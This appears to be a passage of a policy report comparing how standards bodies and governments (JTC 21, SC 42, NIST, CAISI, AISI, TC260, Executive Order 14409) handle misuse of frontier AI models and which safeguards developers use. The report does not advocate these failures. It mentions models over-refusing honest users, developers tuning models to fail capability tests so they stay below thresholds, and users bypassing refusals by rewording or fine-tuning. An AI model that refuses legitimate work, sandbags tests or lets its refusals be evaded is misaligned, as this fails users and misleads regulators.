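CEN and CENELEC sent their own reply, which the Commission attached. Their rules keep working documents internal, and the two organisations pointed to the public enquiry and the vote as the open parts of the process. They also said that they had done more to inform the public about AI than is customary for other standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the trade unions' newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Neither reply removed the main obstacle, a code of conduct that forbids participants to reveal who said what in a meeting, or whom they work for, unless the official minutes contain it or the person agrees.

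The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied on this point. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

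The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) explains that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before giving approval. The Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparent procedures, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission, so the secrecy rules remain unless the Commission or the standards bodies change them.

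The need to stop criminals from learning how to get around a safeguard does not justify the present secrecy rules, because anyone can buy the finished standard, and DIN sells even the risk-management draft, from €173.40. It would be a good reason to withhold a list of test questions about viruses, but the present rules hide the arguments behind the text. If a company's engineer persuaded the group to drop a requirement to detect mass-produced scam messages, readers would see a standard without that requirement and could not find out who had opposed it. Journalists and regulators could learn a good deal from knowing the engineer's employer, which would be of no use to fraudsters.

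BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, had doubts about the system before this dispute began. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), it acknowledges that European bodies have produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades, but considers the system ill-equipped for newer problems such as the risks of AI. The record with ordinary products counts in the system's favour. With a high chair, though, manufacturers and regulators broadly agree on what an accident is, so the committee can concentrate on measurement. JTC 21 also has to decide what counts as an acceptable risk to someone's rights, a political question that engineers have no special authority to answer.

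### ISO/IEC SC 42 and ETSI

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international organisations ISO and IEC, is much more productive than JTC 21. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. These include guidance on the risks of generative AI, a format for reporting AI incidents and a series on testing.

SC 42 can publish more partly because its standards do not have to match the duties in any particular law. These standards can be useful to a company that sells in many countries, and European drafters may adopt them where they fit. But when many national bodies have to agree, they tend to settle on procedures that none of them objects to, as they did in ISO/IEC 42001. An agreed format for incident reports may do more against malicious users, because a gang that several companies have banned is easier to recognise if the companies' reports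 record the same details.

ETSI is the third recognised European standards organisation, alongside CEN and CENELEC. Companies can join it directly instead of going through a national body, which lets it work quickly and gives industry more influence. The Commission sent its request for AI Act standards only to CEN and CENELEC, but ETSI has published its own requirements for securing AI models and systems. These began as a British government code of practice, so a government text can reach a wider audience through an international industry body.

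### NIST and CAISSI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance for companies. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of AI in general.

NIST's AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, produced guidance much closer to a standard against misuse. The first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* appeared in July 2024, nine months after President Biden ordered work of this kind, and a second followed in January 2025. It advises developers to estimate how criminals might use a model before building it, protect it from theft, release it only once they can manage the risk, and watch for misuse afterwards. A small government office wrote a full draft in less than a year on a subject for which Europe has not yet requested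 a standard. But President Trump revoked Biden's order the month the second draft came out, which shows that work that depends on a president's order can lose its backing in a day.

CAISI is in poor condition. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

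Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, but outsiders will struggle to tell while the centre publishes nothing.

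The report compares this with car safety, where the US government crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and bases national standards on them. For AI, President Trump asked leading companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will check compliance. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. A company might want this for good reasons, or because it would rather deal with one federal office than with a different law in every state.

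A testing body can have good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of how a model helped with a virus could itself guide an attacker. It can still report how it tested, what it found overall and whether the company fixed the problem. Without at least that information, the people who write state laws and technical standards have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

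AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of CAISSI. Britain set it up to test models and do research but gave it no regulatory powers. It writes no binding requirements and depends on companies to let it examine models before release.

AISI's influence comes from its expertise. Its own staff run attack simulations and laboratory studies, and it publishes trends across models while leaving out details that would help an attacker. A standards committee could use such results to decide which tests are worth requiring. However, AISI is limited by its dependence on companies for access. A developer that dislikes a finding can be slower to grant access next time, so an institute that needs access has some reason to keep its criticism mild.

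### China's TC260

TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards and works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Standards coded GB are mandatory, and those coded GB/T are recommended. GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025, requires services to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Scammers can crop or strip out these labels, but platforms that check for them will still catch users who leave them in.

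TC260 has also set numerical thresholds for a chatbot's refusals, which European drafters have found difficult to do. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) lists 31 risks and requires companies to build banks of test questions. A service should refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Without the second threshold, a chatbot that refused everything would pass. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

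If the bank of forbidden requests holds 1,000 questions, a service could answer 50 and still pass. That might be tolerable for insults, but it would be far too many for instructions on making a nerve agent, because an attacker needs only one good answer. The companies also build their own question banks, so a high score may partly reflect easy questions.

The larger objection is that the tests also cover political speech. TC260's 31 risks include discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights, but also content that incites people to subvert state power or harms the country's image. The same test can therefore block both fraud and criticism of the government. Without independent courts or open consultation to restrain it, a state that writes its own standards can list dissent as a malicious use as easily as fraud.

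Chinese drafters share some of the concerns about catastrophe behind American state laws. The second version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework is voluntary and sets out principles, leaving detailed requirements to later standards.

### Dividing the work

No body on this list combines authority, expertise, speed, openness and independence, but different bodies can write different parts of a standard. A committee such as JTC 21 could reasonably write the requirements that should last for years, including who must answer for a risk and what a company must record. A public institute like AISI is better placed to write tests for misuse, because these need faster revision and their writers need access to police reports, intelligence and dangerous scientific details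 that nobody should circulate among 200 people.

A harmonised standard could link the two kinds of text by requiring a developer to pass the current version of a test that a public institute maintains. The Commission's proposal of October 2026 would make it easier for European standards to draw on outside specifications. Such a requirement would give the institute considerable power, since changing the test would change what companies must do. CAISSI's recent history suggests that, before receiving this power, an institute needs a director whom the government cannot dismiss at will, a budget fixed for several years and a legal duty to publish its methods.

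## Deciding which models the strictest duties cover

Most AI models could not help anyone make a virus or break into a bank's computers. If the strictest safety duties applied to all of them, universities and small firms would spend a great deal on compliance for very little added protection. Lawmakers therefore reserve these duties for the most capable models, which they identify by how much computation was used to train the model, the developer's revenue, the model's performance in tests, or a regulator's decision about a particular model.

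### Training compute

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (sums and multiplications of decimal numbers). A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its test results or its number of users.

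California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, and Illinois's SB 315 follows California's approach.

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

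6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of California's. The table compares this invented model with two others and a real one, DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
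|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Small | 20 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the rule counts only those 37 billion. This design let DeepSeek train a very large model with about a third of the computation that would have triggered the EU's presumption.

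Lawmakers often favor training compute as a criterion because developers can calculate it before training begins, which gives regulators early notice. Calculating it requires no dangerous experiments, and two engineers with the same records will get nearly the same figure.

However, training computation is only a rough guide to danger. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model can pick up much of the large one's skill in a particular field. The small model in the table could gain a good deal of hacking ability this way while staying below a fifth of the EU line, unless the law also counted the computation used to train the large model.

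Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. A model that writes faulty malware at the first attempt may produce a working version if it can run the code, read the error messages and try a hundred times. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to consider the software around a covered model and the computing power available while it runs, but neither affects whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold.

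The exact threshold hardly matters for common fraud. Training a model that can write convincing fake bank messages takes far fewer than 10^25 operations, so a scammer can easily find one that the strictest duties do not cover.

### Too many models above the EU line

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year, because chips improve and companies spend more on training. In July 2025, the independent experts who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice on systemic risk, warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 within a few years. They had assumed when writing it that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties.

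The drafters object partly on legal grounds, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model can cross the compute threshold while still being well behind them. The drafters suggested raising the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or using other measures such as capability. The Commission could also announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models.

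The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Even with that many people, examining hundreds of models would leave little time for each, including the few that could do the most damage.

If the Commission kept raising the threshold, though, it could free a model from its duties while that model could still help a novice plan a biological attack. A dangerous model does not become harmless when a better one appears. The drafters could reply that restricting an old model achieves little once criminals can get equally good help elsewhere. This is a good reply if that help comes from a model without safeguards. But if all the comparable models have safeguards, removing them from one would give criminals a source of help they did not have before. It would be safer to relax the paperwork for older models and keep the safeguards against catastrophic misuse until tests show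 that they no longer make a difference.

### Revenue

California's heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have both trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. New York sets the same revenue threshold, and Illinois also reserves its heaviest duties for large frontier developers.

The revenue test spares start-ups and universities from costs they might not be able to bear. It is also easy to check, since companies already report their revenue for tax and accounting purposes. But revenue measures what a developer can afford, not how useful its model would be to a criminal. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a model as capable as any on the market and avoid the strictest duties. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue,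 a fast-growing company may also remain exempt for some time after its sales pass the threshold.

Lawmakers could close this gap by counting what a developer spends on training as well as what it earns. Other legislatures borrow from California's test, so its details matter outside the state. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that how California carries out its law will have consequences across the United States and abroad.

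Congress is considering a similar distinction by size. According to *What They're Saying*, a press release from supporters of the original FRONTIER Act, that bill would have created a national framework with risk tiers and required the largest developers to publish safety policies and submit to audits.

### Capability thresholds set by companies

The most direct approach is to test whether a model can do something dangerous. Many developers already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It describes a capability threshold as the point at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice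 through making a known virus needs stronger filters and better protection against theft.

Basing the strictest duties on tests for dangerous skills can cover a small distilled model that a compute threshold would miss, and exempt a large model without those skills. But the developer learns the results only after at least part of the training, when it has already spent most of the money and has a strong reason to release the model. The results also depend on how hard the testers try and which tools they give the model.

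Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to setting such thresholds. They must define and justify tiers of systemic risk, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. These estimates could give the AI Office early warning of a dangerous capability, which it would otherwise learn of only when the model was nearly ready for release.

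The company still chooses where each tier begins. One developer may apply its strongest safeguards once its model can help with a known virus, while another waits until its model can help design a new virus. Someone who wants help with the known virus would then go to the second developer. A company can also raise a threshold when a valuable new model is about to cross it, and its competitors will be tempted to do the same.

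### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, moves the decision from the company to the government, but only for companies that agree to take part. It combines a capability test, which concerns only cyberattacks, with designation by an official.

Section 2, on defence, gave most of the agencies it names 30 days to begin strengthening military and civilian government networks. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, must help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. Agencies must also look for grant money for AI tools that detect such flaws, and hire more security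 specialists.

Section 3 determines which models count as the most capable. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. The NSA's director designates models that reach it as "covered frontier models", after consulting White House advisers, CISA and others. The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which works in three steps:

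1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that controls water pumps. If the software's makers get the model a few weeks before the public, they can find and fix the flaws before an attacker with a subscription can exploit them. But the order does not say how long the partners' head start should last. The researcher Jam Kraprayoon also says in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) that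 hospitals with tight budgets and small security teams will need more than access to a powerful model.

Designation under the order has much weaker effects than classification under the EU AI Act. It does not require the developer to install safeguards or delay a release, even if the model performs alarmingly well in the test. Section 3 also states that it must not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

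The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the framework could become compulsory in practice if most large developers join, because the others would face pressure to join too. It also expects difficulties for foreign developers, whose governments may object if they hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

The institute's researchers broadly welcomed the order but found several gaps. A test of hacking ability can miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but could give a biologist dangerous advice, so they want the government to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities too. This gap matters most for catastrophic misuse. The researchers also want the government to test models that companies never intend to release, since developers often use their most capable models internally first. They doubt that government testers can keep up with the number of new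 models without outside help.

### The secret threshold

A few days before the deadline, observers still did not know what would count as a frontier model or how voluntary the process would be (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The administration finished the framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but did not publish it. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the text was still unavailable to the public (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*), and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised the lack of information.

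The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A realistic test of hacking may contain software flaws that nobody has yet fixed, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Developers could also train their models on published questions, or train them to fail just enough questions to stay below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service might even infer from the choice of tasks which attacks worry the NSA most.

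These reasons for secrecy apply only to the test questions. The government could still publish which abilities it measures, roughly how well a model must do, and how a developer can challenge the result. Developers would then know whether their next model is likely to be covered. Ropes & Gray notes that they may be unable to tell this in advance under the present arrangement, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually does when federal agencies set standards.

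The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The Treasury and CISA formally help develop the test, so the director has less control than this suggests. But the director makes the final decision, and the other agencies would need considerable technical expertise to challenge it. The NSA also hacks foreign networks, which gives it an interest in capable hacking models separate from its role in classifying them.

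The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before officials decide. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order gives no rule for who should get it.

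Research centres would probably catch technical mistakes, but they would be a weaker check on political pressure because the federation wants the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to choose them. Publishing criteria for partners seems more urgent. A bank the government left out could then ask which condition it had failed to meet, and a company with friends in the White House would find it harder to get access it did not need.

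### Restrictions outside the framework

The order's ban on licensing limits only the powers under Section 3. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used export-control power against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

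Five Democratic senators described the episode in a letter, which the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand quoted in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The government first cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way of getting past the model's refusals. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted all the restrictions four days later.

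A regulator that can act against a particular model can respond to a danger that no compute threshold or routine test revealed. If the jailbreak had opened the way to serious attacks, a quick suspension might have prevented harm. But honest users also lost access to the models, including people who used them to defend networks. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that unpredictable decisions may push companies and foreign governments towards Chinese models. Developers may react by making their models refuse too much, and the letter mentions a frontier model whose refusals hindered people investigating cyberattacks. An emergency power would do less damage if the agency had to give its reasons to an independent reviewer within a few days and show why a narrower restriction would not work.

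By December some observers thought government approval of models was already American policy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the proposed MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models before companies use them, even internally. This would close the gap in coverage of unreleased models, which had worried the institute's researchers.

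### A published hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that agencies publish the levels of danger that Executive Order 14409 keeps secret. The proposal is anonymous, so readers cannot tell how much political support it has.

The main problem, according to the proposal, is that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The proposal would have NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then verify that each model's safeguards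 matched its level.

The proposal is based on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. A common scale would correct the main weakness of company tiers by requiring equally strong safeguards for equally dangerous models, so someone who wanted help with a virus would gain nothing by switching developers. It would also spread the work across agencies that understand different weapons, whereas Executive Order 14409 leaves the final decision to one specialist in communications and computer networks.

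The comparison with nuclear material is less helpful for measurement. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and its radioactivity will change little in a year. An AI model can become more dangerous without its parameters changing, if someone gives it better tools or finds a new way past its refusals. The agencies would therefore have to judge the hazard level of the model with its tools and safeguards at a particular date, and repeat that assessment later. Six months may be enough to write a first version of the scale, but it seems optimistic to expect half a dozen agencies to agree in that time on thresholds that testers can apply consistently.

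The agencies would also need a way to choose which models to test, since they could not test them all. Training compute is well suited to this narrower purpose. The agencies could give a short test to any model trained with more than a fairly low amount of compute, then use the result to determine its hazard level and the safeguards it needs. They would need to give the same test to any model distilled from a high-hazard one, regardless of its own training compute, because otherwise a developer could avoid the hazard scale by selling a smaller copy.

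## Requiring safeguards against misuse by a model's own users

For models under the strictest duties, the standard has to specify what developers must do about customers who want to cause harm. Safeguards range from removing dangerous material from the training data to taking the model off the market. Each safeguard also affects honest customers, who send nearly all the requests and sometimes ask the same questions as an attacker.

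### Filtering the training data

Before training begins, a developer can use a program to score each collected document for dangerous content and drop the worst. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) gives biological sequence data and known child sexual abuse images as examples of what to remove.

A model trained on data without instructions for making a virus will struggle to explain how to make one, even to a user who gets past its refusals. But filtering the data may also remove papers that vaccine researchers need, and the developer may have to repeat expensive training to restore them. A model with a search engine can look up some of what the filter removed. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because repairing a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it.

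A standard could require the developer to record what it filtered out and then test whether the finished model still has the knowledge.

### Training the model to refuse

After the main training, the developer shows the model many harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, and adjusts its parameters to make refusals more likely. The developer also includes harmless requests that look similar, so that the model learns to answer those.

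Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but it is easy to undermine. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that models will often comply with a harmful request if someone rewords it or adds extra text. If the developer offers fine-tuning, customers can also weaken the refusals by fine-tuning the model on their own data.

Refusal training can make a model so cautious that it refuses honest users. For example, a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is fatal probably wants to prevent an overdose. A standard therefore has to limit wrong refusals as well as harmful answers, as China's TC260 does.

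### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that estimates how likely each request and answer is to be dangerous. The developer blocks anything that scores above a cut-off. When the developer discovers a new trick for getting around the safeguards, it can update the classifier without retraining the main model.

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier mostly flags people who mean no harm. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 10 million biology questions a day, 100 of them from people planning harm. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. A slower second check then reviews the flagged questions, upholding the flag on 95% of the harmful ones and clearing 99% of the harmless ones.

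| | Harmful questions | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | about 10 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 50,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | 90 | about 500 |

If the developer blocked everything the classifier flagged, it would deny answers to more than 500 honest people for every harmful question it stopped. With the second check, the figure falls to about six. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a similar arrangement, with inexpensive automated scanning first and human review afterwards. However, human review is slow and requires a stranger to read the customer's conversation.

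### Identity checks and monitoring of accounts

A developer can ask customers for a phone number, a payment card or a passport. These checks make it harder for someone to open many accounts or return after a ban. They do less to stop people who use stolen accounts, as the French-speaking activist did when using Claude against European political parties. They also exclude people without the right documents, and a journalist investigating a government may have good reason not to give a developer their passport.

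Developers can monitor use for patterns that aren't visible in a single message. A request for a polite payment reminder from a bank looks harmless, but a user who then asks for 400 variations in five languages is probably impersonating the bank. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to automate this detection, test it regularly and work with cloud companies, online platforms and the police to track misuse.

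The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because the developer has to keep records long enough to see the pattern. A standard could let developers keep ordinary conversations for a short period and those that a classifier has flagged for longer.

### Restricted access for vetted professionals

A developer can withhold a model's most dangerous abilities from the public and offer them to professionals who need them. If virologists have separate access, the developer can block more biology questions from everyone else without stopping the virologists' work.

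Deciding who qualifies is hard. A university email address is weak evidence that someone should qualify, and a competent independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for her. The Federation of American Scientists wants the missing criteria for "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409 to depend on an organisation's function. Presumably a small water utility could then qualify because of what it runs, even if federal officials had never heard of it.

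A standard could require the developer to confirm an applicant's employer and purpose, unlock only the features the work requires, and end access when the person changes jobs. A dishonest employee can still pass these checks, and anyone who steals a vetted account gets a model with fewer safeguards. Vetted accounts therefore need closer monitoring than ordinary ones, which will bother professionals whose work is confidential.

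The developer's own staff may have the least restricted access to its models. For models that pose severe risks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests logging employees' conversations with the model, limiting access to certain employees, or requiring several employees to use it together.

### Withdrawing a model

If other safeguards fail, the developer can return to an earlier version of the model or withdraw it. Withdrawal stops all misuse of the model through the developer's own service, but it also stops honest use. Anthropic's customers, for example, lost access to two models that the company had to disable in June 2026. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

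A developer that would lose most of its revenue by withdrawing a model has a strong reason to wait for more evidence first. A standard can reduce this temptation by requiring the developer to decide before release what evidence would lead to withdrawal, and to keep an older version ready. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests drills for urgent cases of misuse.

### The Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists several of these safeguards as examples but leaves the choice to the company. The chapter's first five commitments describe how the company should choose.

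1. The company writes its Safety and Security Framework, including its risk tiers and the safeguards for each. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it and reviews the framework at least once a year after release.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm. Every company must consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
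3. It analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, working out how the harm would unfold, and estimating its probability and severity. It continues to monitor the model after release.
4. It compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that users may get around. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.
5. It installs safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. If it found the risks unacceptable, it must then repeat the assessment.

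The company must complete the full cycle at least before it puts a model on the market.

The commitments clearly cover malicious users, since the entries on weapons and cyberattacks both include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". However, ordinary fraud is not among the four specified risks, and child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent appear only as examples to consider when a company looks for further risks. The company may conclude that these examples are not systemic risks, so the Code is much weaker against everyday misuse than against catastrophes.

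Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) judged the chapter far more rigorous than industry practice at the time. It argued that companies cannot adjust their risk tiers to suit a particular release because they must define them beforehand. This seems too optimistic, since a company can revise its framework before its next model. It must record the change and its reasons and send the new version to the AI Office. The public may learn little about these changes, because companies need to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

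OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had announced their support by the time CSET wrote in July 2025, and Meta had refused to sign. The Commission's list of signatories that August also included Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

### NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance follows a similar cycle but deals only with deliberate misuse. The second draft, from January 2025, has seven objectives and 20 practices.

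| Objective | Practices |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse | Forecast the model's abilities from similar models; describe who might misuse it and how; estimate the likelihood and harm |
| 2. Plan | Match dangerous abilities to safeguards; plan the resources and timetable |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Assess the risk of theft; secure the model accordingly |
| 4. Measure the risk | Test the model's dangerous abilities; have a red team attack the safeguards |
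| 5. Reduce the risk before release | Install proportionate safeguards; assess the remaining risk; change or delay the release if necessary |
| 6. Monitor and respond | Look for misuse; respond to incidents; open reporting channels; protect outside researchers from legal action; pay people who find flaws |
| 7. Disclose | Publish transparency reports; share risk-management methods; report misuse |

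It covers sexual images of children and of people who have not consented, as well as weapons and hacking. It also advises cloud companies, app stores and websites that host models, none of which are bound by the Code's commitments.

The institute asks developers to assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools, including existing AI models. This has the same weakness as measuring uplift against last year's model, except that developers can point to competitors' models as well as their own.

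In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI in response to the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues objected that developers could not tell whether the guidance applied to them. They estimated that at least 180 existing models met the clear parts of the definition, such as having tens of billions of parameters, but whether a model performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security was open to dispute. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The second draft kept the definition. It asks developers to document why they considered the risk adequately managed, a weaker version of a safety case.

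SIIA, a trade association for the software industry, complained that nobody could yet measure misuse risk well enough to follow some of the practices. It wanted the institute to label those practices "aspirational". The institute partly accepted the point in a footnote to the second draft, which says that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with present science.

NIST has not finished AI 800-1. The comment period ended on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later step. An overview that NIST (2026) presented in March omits AI 800-1 but includes later documents in the same series on automated tests, statistics and monitoring after release, as well as plans for guidance on AI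 agents and on preventing distillation.

These documents replace some of the guidance on measuring and monitoring misuse, but none focuses on the decision to restrict or delay a dangerous model. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its general AI Risk Management Framework, which is separate from AI 800-1. NIST appears to have shelved the AI 800-1 draft without formally withdrawing it. Developers can still follow it, but no federal office is updating it.

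### Is crime "reasonably foreseeable misuse"?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the risks that arise "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines this misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Neither article mentions crime, but deliberate crimes can be foreseeable. For example, anyone who has worked with police databases could predict that an officer might illegally use a face-recognition system to follow a former partner.

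On the narrow reading, the provider does not have to plan for deliberate misuse by users. Product law traditionally deals with careless or mistaken customers, and does not expect a kitchen knife manufacturer to prevent stabbings. Several older EU product directives limit foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The AI Act also deals with hostile outsiders separately, in its article on cybersecurity. Its recital on the risks of general-purpose models refers to "intentional misuse", a phrase legislators could also have used in Article 9.

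On the wide reading, only predictability matters. The definition has no exception for crime, and the recital that explains Article 9 refers to "readily predictable human behaviour" without the word "lawful". Under ISO 14971, the standard for managing medical device risks, foreseeable misuse can be intentional. This supports the wide reading only slightly, since a nurse who skips a safety check to save time misuses a device intentionally without wishing anyone harm.

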